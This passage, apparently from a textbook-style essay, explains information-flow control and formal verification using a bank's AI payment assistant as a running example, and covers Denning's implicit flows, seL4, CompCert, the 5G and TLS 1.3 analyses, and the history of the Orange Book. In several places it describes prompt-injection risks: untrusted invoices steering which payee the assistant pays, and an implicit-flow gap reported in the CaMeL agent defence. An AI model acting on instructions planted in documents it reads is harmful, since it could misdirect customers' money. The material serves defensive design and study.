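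For R1, the bank gives the payee and amount fields of the transfer tool a label without the untrusted mark. R2 needs more marks, because a balance is secret from the neighbours but not from its owner. The bank could use a separate secrecy mark for each customer without changing the rule for joining labels.

Labels are awkward to apply to language models because a model reads its input as one text, and any part of that text may influence any word it writes. Garby and colleagues therefore label the whole conversation with the join of all its messages' labels. Once the model has read an untrusted invoice, every account number it writes in that conversation is labelled untrusted, even one that the customer typed. Designers of secure agents need ways to keep the sources separate, which a later section describes.

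### Leaks that copy nothing

Labels are easy to follow when a program copies a value from one variable to another. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, call this an explicit flow. They also give a two-line example of an implicit flow, in which nothing copies the secret:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Suppose x is secret and is either 0 or 1, with 0 meaning the customer is overdrawn. When the program ends, y always equals x, although no instruction copied x into y.

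Now suppose the bank's software updates labels only when the program assigns a value. If x is 0, the program changes y inside a branch that depends on a secret, so careful software marks y as secret. If x is 1, the program skips the assignment, so y stays 1 and unmarked. Anyone allowed to read unmarked data can then see y and learn that the customer is not overdrawn.

In this example the software at least marks y in one of the two cases. A slightly longer program, which Denning credits to Fenton, avoids the mark in both. Here a is the secret:

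```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| After line | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b and c are false, no marks | b and c are false, no marks |
| 2 | c is still false, no mark | c is true, marked secret |
| 3 | b is true, no mark | b is still false, no mark |

Either way, b ends up equal to a but unmarked, because the software does not track the information carried by the skipped assignments.

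One solution is to analyse the program's text before running it and mark every variable that a branch could change, whether or not the program takes the branch. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can decide exactly which programs leak, because such a procedure could also determine whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which is provably unsolvable. Their check therefore raises false alarms, rejecting some harmless programs, such as one that copies a secret only if x is both zero and not zero.

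Designers still miss implicit flows. Garby and colleagues found this one in CaMeL, a system for protecting AI agents, fifty years after Denning described it. Implicit flows also matter for R1. Suppose an assistant pays one saved payee if the invoice contains the word "urgent" and another if it does not. Both account numbers are trusted, but the sender of the invoice has chosen which one is paid.

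### Why the bank needs endorsement

The formula for R1 does not yet include endorsement, the customer's approval of the details on an invoice. Without endorsement, the command "pay the attached invoice" would have to result in payment to the same account, or to none, whether the invoice came from the plumber or the electrician.

Realistic policies therefore need exceptions. Goguen and Meseguer already allowed for them with conditional noninterference, which forbids an influence only under stated conditions. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) pairs endorsement with declassification, which relaxes secrecy instead. Let e be the payee and amount that the customer approves. For a single payment, R1 becomes:

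> For every c, e, u and u', if both runs make a transfer, then payee(c, e, u) = payee(c, e, u') and amount(c, e, u) = amount(c, e, u').

This version follows from R3. If every transfer must match an authorisation and the customer has authorised only e, then both runs pay exactly e. The bank can therefore guarantee a property of pairs of runs by checking each run separately. R3 also rules out behaviour that noninterference allows, such as an assistant sending every payment to the same fraudster whatever the invoice says.

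Neither requirement prevents the loss if a customer approves the account number on a forged invoice. The bank can reduce this risk by limiting what it endorses. In an example from *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011), a program releases information only if a requested time is in the past. The requester controls that time, so the program checks it before endorsing it. The bank could similarly check that an account belongs to the company named on the invoice before asking the customer to approve it.

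*Nonmalleable Information Flow* adds a restriction called transparent endorsement, under which a program should not endorse information that its provider could not have seen. For example, an invoice might read "amount due: your current balance". If the assistant fills in the figure and the customer approves it without thinking, the sender gets the money and also learns the balance. Under transparent endorsement, the bank would reject the amount because it depends on a secret that the sender could not see.

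Endorsements also help reviewers decide where to look. In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) studied a small programming language with a checker for information flow. They proved that if a program passes the check, an attacker who can interfere throughout its run can achieve no more than one who can act only at the endorsements and declassifications, so reviewers can concentrate on those statements. The theorem does not cover the bank's assistant, which is not written in this language, but it is a good reason to keep endorsements few and explicit.

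Formal notation does not by itself make a requirement checkable. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same command to delete a file can be legitimate or an attack, depending on who asked for it and why. They define four properties that take this context into account, including that instructions come from authorised sources and that each action serves the user's objective. Checking these properties would require functions that identify, for example, which input contained the instruction the agent followed, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist. R1 and R3 cover much less, but they refer only to events and values the bank can record.

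### What formalising revealed about 5G

The bank has found an omission in R3 that allowed double payments, without writing any code. 5G mobile networks provide a much larger example. The standards group 3GPP published the final version of its first 5G security specification in June 2018, when no 5G-specific hardware was publicly available. In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication*, Basin, Radomirović and colleagues (2018) examined the protocol that a phone and a network use to confirm each other's identity and agree on encryption keys. They had to extract its precise goals and assumptions from 722 pages in four documents, and in doing so found that important goals were missing and some stated ones were flawed.

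They then used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to find the minimum assumptions each goal needed. Some critical authentication goals failed until the two sides had confirmed that they shared the same key, a step that the standard did not clearly require. Others held only under assumptions missing from the standard.

*It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most serious flaw could have caused a network to bill one customer for another's usage. 3GPP fixed all the reported flaws except one, which lets an attacker compromise the privacy of a user's identity by replaying messages. Most of the project's effort, several person-months, went into understanding the specification. Writing the formal model was then relatively quick, but the proofs took further months.

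The 5G analysis came after 3GPP had published its final text, but researchers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. They found behaviour that weakened authentication in some implementations, early enough to influence the final standard.

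## Proving that conventional software is secure

Once the bank has written R3 as a formula, it can try to prove that its payment software satisfies the formula. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a system or a model of it meets its specification in every case covered. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) ranks verification methods by effort and by the strength of what they prove, and the methods that take the least effort give the weakest guarantees. A compiler can automatically rule out some common mistakes in millions of lines of code, while proving that a program does exactly what its specification requires has taken experts years.

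### Types and memory safety

A type system sorts the values in a program into kinds, such as numbers and text, and rejects programs that mix them up. The check happens before the program runs and covers every possible run, so it is a modest proof. The bank could use types for part of R1. It would give one type to account numbers from invoices and another to account numbers that a customer has approved, and write the transfer function to accept only the approved type. If a programmer passes it a number straight from an invoice, the compiler rejects the program. This catches explicit flows, but not an assistant that chooses between two approved payees because the invoice contains the word "urgent".

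Some languages also guarantee memory safety, meaning that a program accesses only memory it is allowed to use. C and C++ leave this to the programmer. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in the cryptographic library OpenSSL in 2014, came from a missing check on the length of a message. An attacker could send a short message labelled as a long one, and the server would fill its reply with whatever lay next in memory, which could include secret keys.

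The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects ordinary code that might use a piece of memory after releasing it. If a running Rust program is about to read past the end of a list, it stops. The bank's customers might then find the service down, but their keys stay secret.

Google began writing new parts of its Android operating system in memory-safe languages while leaving much of the old code in place. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google's engineers also spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar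 size.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 for Android's C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines. People have also had much longer to find flaws in the older C and C++ code. But even if the Rust code contains another 99 undiscovered flaws, its density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

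The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware. Memory safety also doesn't ensure that the bank makes the right payments, so a memory-safe program could still pay the wrong person or send the plumber's €80 twice.

### Checking a design

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. For the bank's payments, engineers might model an order that can be waiting, authorised, sent or confirmed, and a connection that can drop at any moment. They would then use the checker to find out whether any sequence of steps leads to two transfers with the same order number. If one does, the checker would output that sequence, such as the dropped connection and retry that paid the plumber twice.

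The number of states grows quickly. Ten orders with four possible states each give about a million combinations, and twenty give about a trillion. Engineers therefore usually check a few orders at a time and rely on most design errors showing up in small cases.

Fisher and colleagues describe how Amazon Web Services adopted model checking for its distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate. People reason badly about one-in-a-million events, but in systems as large as Amazon's, such events happen every second.

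Protocol designers use related tools. In 2016, Cas Cremers and three colleagues applied Tamarin, the tool behind the 5G analysis, to draft 10 of TLS 1.3. The draft met its main security goals in their model. When they added a feature planned for the next draft, which let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection was open, Tamarin found an attack. In one example, the client visits a website that the attacker runs, while the attacker connects to the client's bank and arranges for the two connections to have matching details. When the bank asks for proof of identity, the attacker forwards the request to the client. The client's signature also works at the bank because the signed data does not tie it to one connection. The working group confirmed the problem and could fix it before publishing the standard in 2018.

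Proving that a design is correct does not prove that the code programmers write from it is correct. Antithesis, which sells software testing, argues that a formal design prevents many bugs but that the finished code is only as reliable as the programmers' assumptions. The company has a commercial reason to stress this, but the point is correct.

### From a contract to a proof obligation

Automated verifiers work on the code itself. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus checks programs in Rust, and SPARK checks programs in a restricted form of Ada. In each, programmers attach a contract to a piece of code, stating what must be true before the code runs and what it guarantees afterwards. The verifier turns the contract and the code into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to a separate program called a solver.

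Suppose the bank limits how much a customer can send in a day. Here *spent* is today's total so far, *m* is the amount of the next payment and *new* is the updated total:

```
requires  0 ≤ spent ≤ limit  and  m ≥ 0
ensures   0 ≤ new ≤ limit

if spent + m ≤ limit then new := spent + m
else new := spent
```

The verifier considers each route through the code separately. When the program accepts the payment, *new* equals *spent + m*, so the verifier puts that expression into the "ensures" line. It may assume the "requires" line and the condition that led the program down this route. The proof obligation is:

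> If 0 ≤ spent ≤ limit, m ≥ 0 and spent + m ≤ limit, then 0 ≤ spent + m ≤ limit.

The solver searches for numbers that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false, but none exist. The upper bound is already among the assumptions, and the sum cannot be negative because neither part is. When the program rejects the payment, the total does not change, so the obligation is trivial. The contract therefore holds for every possible amount.

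If the programmer had forgotten to require *m ≥ 0*, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as *spent = 0* and *m = −50*. A payment of minus €50 might take money out of the payee's account.

This reasoning treats the numbers as ordinary integers, but many programs store them in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. Suppose the bank counts in cents and the customer has spent one cent today. A payment of 2,147,483,647 cents, about €21 million, can make the sum wrap around to a negative number, which is below the limit, so the program accepts the payment. Verus and SPARK therefore add an obligation that the sum never exceeds the largest value, and here the solver cannot prove it. The programmer can fix the code by testing *m ≤ limit − spent* instead, which cannot overflow because *spent* lies between zero and the limit.

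Loops can repeat any number of times, so the programmer supplies an invariant, as in the argument for R3, and the solver checks that each repetition preserves it. If the solver fails to prove a true obligation, the programmer adds intermediate steps. Solvers fail in this way less often than they used to. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment with solvers for a simpler kind of logic, all running on the same machine. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

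The daily-limit contract has two weaknesses. A program that refuses every payment satisfies it, and the contract protects the bank only if the calling code respects the "requires" line. A verified caller must be proved to do so, but a request from a customer's phone comes with no such proof, so the bank must check the amount when it arrives.

### Proving a kernel and a compiler

For the strongest guarantees, people write a formal proof themselves in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step. This method is not limited to small models or to statements that a solver can settle on its own.

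The best-known result is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible and moves everything else, such as file storage, into ordinary programs. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work.

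Heiser, one of seL4's creators, says the original proof used 200,000 lines of Isabelle to verify 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new research. The team finished the original proof in July 2009 and has kept extending it, and the proofs now exceed a million lines.

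The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* sets out the main theorems:

- **Functional correctness:** the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes and in no other way.
- **Binary correctness:** the machine code does what the functional correctness proof assumes the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- **Integrity:** the kernel prevents an application from modifying data without authorisation.
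- **Availability:** it prevents an application from interfering with other applications' access to resources.
- **Confidentiality:** it prevents an application from learning information from others without explicit authorisation.

The team proved the last three properties for the specification, and functional correctness extends them to the code. The confidentiality theorem is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. All three properties depend on how engineers configure the system. If they give two programs write access to each other's memory, for example, the kernel will not isolate those programs from each other.

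The verified kernel is still fast. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. The proofs cover some versions of the kernel more fully than others. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was still unfinished in March 2026, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* has since announced its completion. Heiser notes that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

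CompCert, a compiler for the C language, took only three person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof. Its main theorem is that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why this was easier than verifying a kernel. The theorem is short, whereas nobody can state concisely what a kernel should do. A compiler also works in separate stages, so Xavier Leroy, who built CompCert, could prove each stage correct separately.

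An independent group tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs, and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in an unproved early stage and in its description of the hardware. After six years of processor time, Csmith had found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, although it found some in the middle stages of every other compiler tested.

### Attacking proved software

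The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether such proofs stop real attackers. Its HACMS programme began by giving professional penetration testers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. The testers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. For instance, they took over a small quadcopter in flight after commanding it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

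Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, mostly in languages designed to rule out memory errors. They proved that it was memory-safe and that it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. After 16 months the testers had another six weeks to break in, again with all the source code and design documents, and failed.

For the next, harder round, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided it into two compartments. One held the verified code for flying and communication, and the other held ordinary Linux with an unverified camera program. The testers started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment. They destroyed the camera program during a flight but could not get out of the compartment or interfere with the flight. They also failed against a helicopter with a similar design that was large enough to carry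 two people.

Fisher and colleagues, some of them at DARPA, had a stake in this result. The tests excluded physical and hardware attacks, and a failed attack is weaker evidence of security than a proof. Still, the testers had far better access than most criminals would, and they had easily compromised the original software.

The vehicle survived a complete takeover of its camera program, even though nobody had proved anything about that program. This is the most useful part of the example for a bank, which can isolate a language model in the same way so that a compromised assistant cannot read the payment credentials. But isolation does not stop the model from sending harmful requests through the channel it is allowed to use, so the bank still needs the check in R3.

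Amazon uses proof for that sort of check. Its language Cedar lets companies write rules about who may do what, and software permits or refuses each request according to those rules. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of this software in Lean. They proved that the model refuses any request that no rule permits, which is the principle of fail-safe defaults, and that one forbidding rule overrides any number of permitting ones. Customers run a separate, faster program written in Rust. Amazon has not proved that program correct, but it feeds random rules and requests to both it and the Lean model and compares the answers. In 2024 the engineers reported that the proofs had exposed 4 bugs and random testing another 21. This approach leaves some uncertainty about the Rust program but avoids the effort of a proof like seL4's. That effort may be falling, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software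 verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports AI-written proofs of security properties for 123 libraries.

### Bugs at the edges of a proof

Every proof relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including parts that nobody has proved correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the trusted computing bases of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 involved the thin layer that connects proved code to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

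One of Verdi's bugs closely resembles SQL injection. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but did not mark those that were part of a client's data. A client could therefore hide an extra command inside an ordinary request. The proof covered how the server handled commands after unverified code had separated them, so the server handled the hidden command correctly, as if the client had been entitled to send it.

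IronFleet's specification had a gap like the one in the bank's first version of R3. The code carried out repeated requests only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification, even though an application that relied on the feature could then have paid someone twice. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove.

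Two faults in the verification tools were more alarming, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs. Verdi could also crash in code generated from a verified program, when a server catching up from far behind ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not cover.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. Three prototypes are a small sample, but as with CompCert, the bugs were mostly in the parts just outside the proof.

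### Hardware and mathematics

seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover Spectre, the processor attack mentioned earlier. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts executing them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can time memory accesses to find out what is in the cache and deduce a secret from that.

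The seL4 proof uses a model of the processor in which execution time cannot be observed. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the proof therefore does not cover timing channels. The theorem is still true of the model, but an attacker on a real processor can measure how long operations take.

Proofs about protocols depend on cryptography in a similar way. Tamarin's analysis of TLS 1.3 assumes that an attacker cannot decrypt a message or forge a signature without the right key. On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that researchers at the two AI companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms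 designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which proofs now rest on a weaker assumption. A proof assistant would find no error in a proof of a protocol, because the proof would still establish that the protocol is secure if the cryptography is. Both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. A bank that specified "confidential messages" and left the choice of cipher to its engineers, as the UK's *Cyber Security Advisory* recommends, can replace the algorithm without rewriting its requirements.

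### A shorter list of things to trust

Defenders of verification reply that all software depends on assumptions, and that a proof makes the unproved part smaller and forces people to write it down. The evidence on size supports them. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines that users must trust, whereas the faulty connecting parts in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied typically came to a few hundred. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, list what remained unproved in seL4: hand-written assembly code, start-up code, cache management and the hardware.

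A written list also shows testers where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unproved parts, especially where they meet proved code, and it found 13 of the 16 bugs. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since 2009, but some in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance, one of the items on the 2014 list. A later release that year fixed more problems outside the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported.

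The reply is weaker where nobody thought to write an assumption down. Verdi's developers had not listed a limit on memory, and Chapar's designers relied on a library function whose documentation omitted the behaviour that corrupted their data. Writing a proof exposes many hidden assumptions, but only those that can be expressed in the model.

For R3, the bank's list might include these assumptions: the payment system accepts no credentials except the authorisation program's, the customer's screen shows the same values that the program checks, nobody can forge an approval, and the database keeps a record of which authorisations the bank has used. The last one is easy to overlook. Verdi could lose data if a server crashed at the wrong moment, because it erased an old copy before the new one was safely on disk. If the bank's database did the same, it might lose the record that order 17 had gone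 through, and the proved program would pay the plumber again. Testers can look for this fault by cutting the power during a payment.

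## Why security and proof were left until late

The single authorisation check in R3 is an old idea. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that in 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force recommended building a "reference monitor" into computers that hold classified data. The monitor would approve or refuse every access to information, protect itself from tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. Yet for decades most companies sold software without one and patched it after attacks. Researchers have variously blamed the market, the way teams organise their work, a famous critique of program proof, and a government scheme that failed to create demand.

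### Who pays for insecurity

Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. His best evidence came from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that banks spend their security budgets better when they bear the losses.

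Buyers also cannot see how secure a product is. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who expect an even mix will pay $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so buyers learn to expect a bad one and the price falls to $1,000. A bank comparing two AI assistants is in a similar position. If one vendor has carefully isolated the transfer tool and the other has not, the demonstrations look the same and the careless vendor can charge less.

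Being early to market matters more in software than in most industries, because a platform becomes more valuable as more people use it and write programs for it. Anderson therefore considers it rational to release a product early and get it right by version 3. Strict security can also drive away the outside developers a platform needs. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator rights, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

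Independent testing is the usual remedy, but under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating product security, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory.

This explanation works well for vendors, who can pass the losses on, but less well for armed forces, which suffer from their own insecure computers and still struggled to get better ones.

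### Requirements that no demonstration can show

Textbooks commonly divide requirements into functional ones, which describe what a system does, and "non-functional" ones such as speed, ease of use and security. This grouping makes it seem that a team can improve security gradually later, as it might speed up a slow app. That approach works badly for R3, which requires every transfer to go through one program. This is hard to arrange after several teams have each built their own way of sending money.

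In iterative development, teams work in short rounds and show the customer something at the end of each. After two weeks a team can show an assistant paying an invoice. The team has no comparable way to show that no invoice can redirect a payment, so approval tends to go to work on features.

But the neglect of security is older than these methods. Lipner quotes a US defence task force, which reported in 1970 that commercial operating systems had not included security control. Iterative teams can also fix defects early. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 projects that mostly worked in iterations, and the developers fixed 44% of the recorded defects before coding. Working methods probably prolonged the neglect of security more than they caused it.

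### The case against program proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave an intellectual reason for not attempting proof at all. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and confidence grows if it survives. The paper describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who had announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third proof supported the Americans.

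De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs can never be tested through reading and discussion, as mathematical proofs are, because nobody will read them. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof. If people cannot read and discuss a proof, they can only accept it on faith.

De Millo and colleagues also had practical objections to verification. Someone has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. Programs change constantly, and a proof about one version may not carry over to one that differs by a single line. Finally, a certificate of correctness may tempt designers to remove safety margins. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time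 errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never report any real program as verified.

Allan Pomerantz (1979), in a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal that published the paper, welcomed its explanation of why a business manager need not look for formal proofs of correctness. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later credited the paper with excellent observations but said it presented a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect far too much of it. He conceded that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

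The prediction was wrong, as seL4 and CompCert show. It wrongly assumed that people have to read the whole proof. A proof assistant checks the steps, so people can concentrate on the theorem, the assumptions and the checker, which are much shorter than the proof. Those parts get the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues valued, including the outside tests of CompCert and the search for bugs by Fonseca and colleagues.

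The objection about specifications has held up better. IronFleet's specification had a gap that its valid proof could not reveal. The objection about change was really about the effort proofs required, which was still high when the seL4 team wrote its first proof.

The paper may have done some damage to the field. According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, funding for program verification fell and students were discouraged from entering the field. Lipton (2019) reports that his title, *A Polemical Overreach*, came from a colleague of the editor who was about to reprint the paper in a collection of classics.

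Still, the paper cannot have been the main obstacle, because the US military went on paying for verification. By 1980 the official running the Pentagon's computer security programme had made verification its main investment in new technology. Progress was slow because verifying code took a long time and few people could do it. On one project, highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and fewer than 200 people had the skill. At four lines a day, one specialist would need more than ten years to verify 10,000 lines.

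Demand for proof was also weak. Tony Hoare, who had laid much of the groundwork for program proof in 1969, wrote in 1995 that the world "just does not suffer significantly" from the problems the research was meant to solve. This was reasonable for accidental failures, since testing catches most of the bugs that users run into by chance, but attackers deliberately look for the bugs that testing misses.

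### The Orange Book and the VAX kernel

The US government tried to create the missing demand. In August 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems, which became known as the Orange Book. Class C2 required ordinary protections, such as logs of who did what and permissions that users set on their own files. The B classes added secrecy labels that users could not override. For A1, the top class, the vendor had to use formal methods to show that the system's design satisfied a mathematical model of security. Drafts had included a higher class that required proof of the code itself, but the final version only discussed it as a future possibility.

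The officials behind the scheme expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up, but Lipner's tally shows that few did. Of 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1, the lowest of the B classes. Only four were at A1, and the tally counts new versions of the same product separately.

In 1981 Digital Equipment Corporation began work on a security kernel for its VAX computers, a small program that would keep users with different clearances apart. A prototype was running by 1984, and customers began testing the finished system in late 1989. The tests went well, but Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, who managed the group and was responsible for the decision, says that too few customers wanted it. By then the hardware was old and slow, the kernel could not connect to Ethernet networks, and many customers had replaced shared computers with individual workstations.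 Export controls would also have interfered with sales to allied countries.

Honeywell had reached A1 with its SCOMP system, but it sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the class below, and Honeywell decided to do no more formal work.

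For both companies, proof and evaluation took years, so a highly rated product was expensive and out of date when it went on sale. Government buyers who had asked for strong security then waived the requirement and bought something cheaper and newer. Vendors had to recover their costs from a handful of customers, which kept prices high.

Buyers could see the Orange Book label but mostly declined to pay for it. This complicates Anderson's account, because if buyers avoid secure products when they cannot recognise them, a trustworthy label should help. Anderson praised the Orange Book because the government relied on the products that it evaluated.

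The label was a poor fit for many buyers, though, because it tied strong proof to features for handling classified documents. Banks worry more about someone altering a payment than about separating "secret" from "top secret". A bank that wanted something like R3 proved would have had to buy secrecy controls it didn't need. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about demand for proof of properties that commercial buyers care about.

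Lipner thinks the scheme did more harm than good, because it led researchers and vendors to spend years on features that customers never used. Products evaluated under its successor, the Common Criteria, fared no better than others when independent researchers began looking for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s.

### Obstacles that practitioners name

Surveys suggest that people who know formal methods value them but find them hard to use. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America. Respondents generally considered the methods useful and intended to use them more, but rated them poorly for ease of use. The main difficulties were applying the methods to large systems and finding people with the right skills and education.

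Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol questioned 130 experts for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. The experts most often chose engineers' lack of training as an obstacle. They also blamed academic tools that nobody maintains professionally and a poor fit with the way companies develop products.

Both surveys reached people already interested in the subject. A manager who has never considered formal methods would probably give other reasons, starting with the fact that no customers ask for them. But the answers are consistent with the history of the A1 systems, where skilled people were scarce and the tools were slow.

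### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

Advocates of early security often argue that it saves more than it costs. In the usual version, an error that costs 1 unit to fix during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. A widely used textbook by Roger Pressman gives these ratios, and many later writers attribute them to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute".

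Laurent Bossavit, in *Rubric*, traced the figures to course notes from 1981. The institute was a training programme for IBM's own staff, and Bossavit found nothing to suggest it produced the figures. If any project data exist, they date from 1981 or earlier. The programmer Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, concludes that the study does not exist. Wayne also finds almost no empirical evidence that formal methods make software cheaper to deliver, because hardly anyone has studied the question.

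A better source for the general claim is *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by Barry Boehm that draws on large projects at IBM and three other companies in the 1970s. Menzies and colleagues found that nearly every later citation leads back to Boehm's work. His data points are unpublished, and he also reported a much flatter curve for small projects. One later article listed nine studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real data from several projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

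Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on their 171 projects, which ran between 2006 and 2014. Developers had logged when they introduced each defect, when they removed it and how long the work took.

| Defect introduced in | Removed in | Median minutes per defect |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 |
| Requirements | Code inspection | 13 |
| Requirements | System test | 24 |
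| Design | Design review | 11 |
| Design | System test | 13 |
| Code | Code review | 10 |
| Code | System test | 13 |

Nothing here resembles a hundredfold increase. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the largest significant one was a factor of three.

The result has limits. Most of the projects were small, lasting a median of about two months, and about a quarter of the defects were in comments and messages. All the teams used a development method from the Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the researchers. Fix times also varied so much that the analysis could have missed a moderate increase. Most importantly, the data stop before release, while the 60-to-100 figure is about defects fixed after release. Large projects at Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios above 100 for defects found after delivery, but have not published their data.

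Advocates of early security should therefore argue from the damage a flaw can cause instead of quoting the ratio. Suppose the bank could fix a flaw in its assistant for the same €1,000 before or after launch. If the flaw has a 5% chance of letting fraudsters take €200,000 before it is fixed, waiting costs an average of €10,000. The bank can estimate these numbers for its own system. A vendor might decide differently, because if customers bear the €200,000 loss, the vendor saves nothing by acting early unless the law makes it liable.

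Some early decisions are also hard to reverse, regardless of how hard the average defect is to fix. Menzies and colleagues cite a missile defence system on which design changes took about twice as much effort as changes to code and tests. Rerouting all of a bank's transfers through one check after launch would be a design change.

### Machine learning repeats the pattern

Companies adopted machine learning first and thought about attackers later, much as they had with earlier software. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

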